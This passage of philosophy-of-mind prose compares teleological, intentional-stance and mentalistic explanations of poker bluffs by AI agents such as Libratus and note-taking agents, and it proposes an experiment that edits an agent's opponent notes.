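Csibra and Gergely's version of teleological explanation correctly explains bluffs that work. The agent bets to win the pot, and betting is a good way to win it because the rival is ready to fold. (The reason-based version has more trouble here, as it does with any contest in which the players' goals exclude each other.) But half of all bluffs in this equilibrium fail, and when the rival is going to call, betting is a bad way to win the pot. As with the choice of lanes in the dock case, an observer can explain the random policy by its average results, but she needs teleology-in-perspective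 to explain a particular failed bluff.

The intentional stance easily explains failed bluffs, since an agent can have good grounds to expect a fold and still be wrong. An observer can also use it to predict how often an agent will bluff, if she specifies what she means by "rational". If an opponent calls every bet, an agent that maximises its expected winnings will notice and stop bluffing. Libratus would have continued, because it didn't adapt its strategy to exploit particular opponents. To predict Libratus correctly, the observer has to assume that it guards against the worst that any opponent could do. She can then say that it "wants" its opponent to think its hand is strong, even though it didn't base the bet on an estimate of that opponent's habits.

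A mentalist would treat Libratus and the note-taking agents differently. If the agent that faced Doyle bluffed because it believed he would fold, it should bluff him less once it believes otherwise, regardless of how he actually plays. Nearly half the agents' descriptions of their opponents were wrong, so on this account the notes should predict these bluffs better than the opponents' actual habits do. The mentalistic account is probably right about such bluffs, but it explains less about the simple ones, which the agents also made without notes and which may come from a general habit of betting with weak hands.

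Lin and Hou didn't test whether the notes caused the bluffs. An experimenter could test this by changing "folds to aggression" to "never folds" in the agent's file and dealing it the same cards. If the agent still raised with a nine and a six, its belief about Doyle was not the reason.
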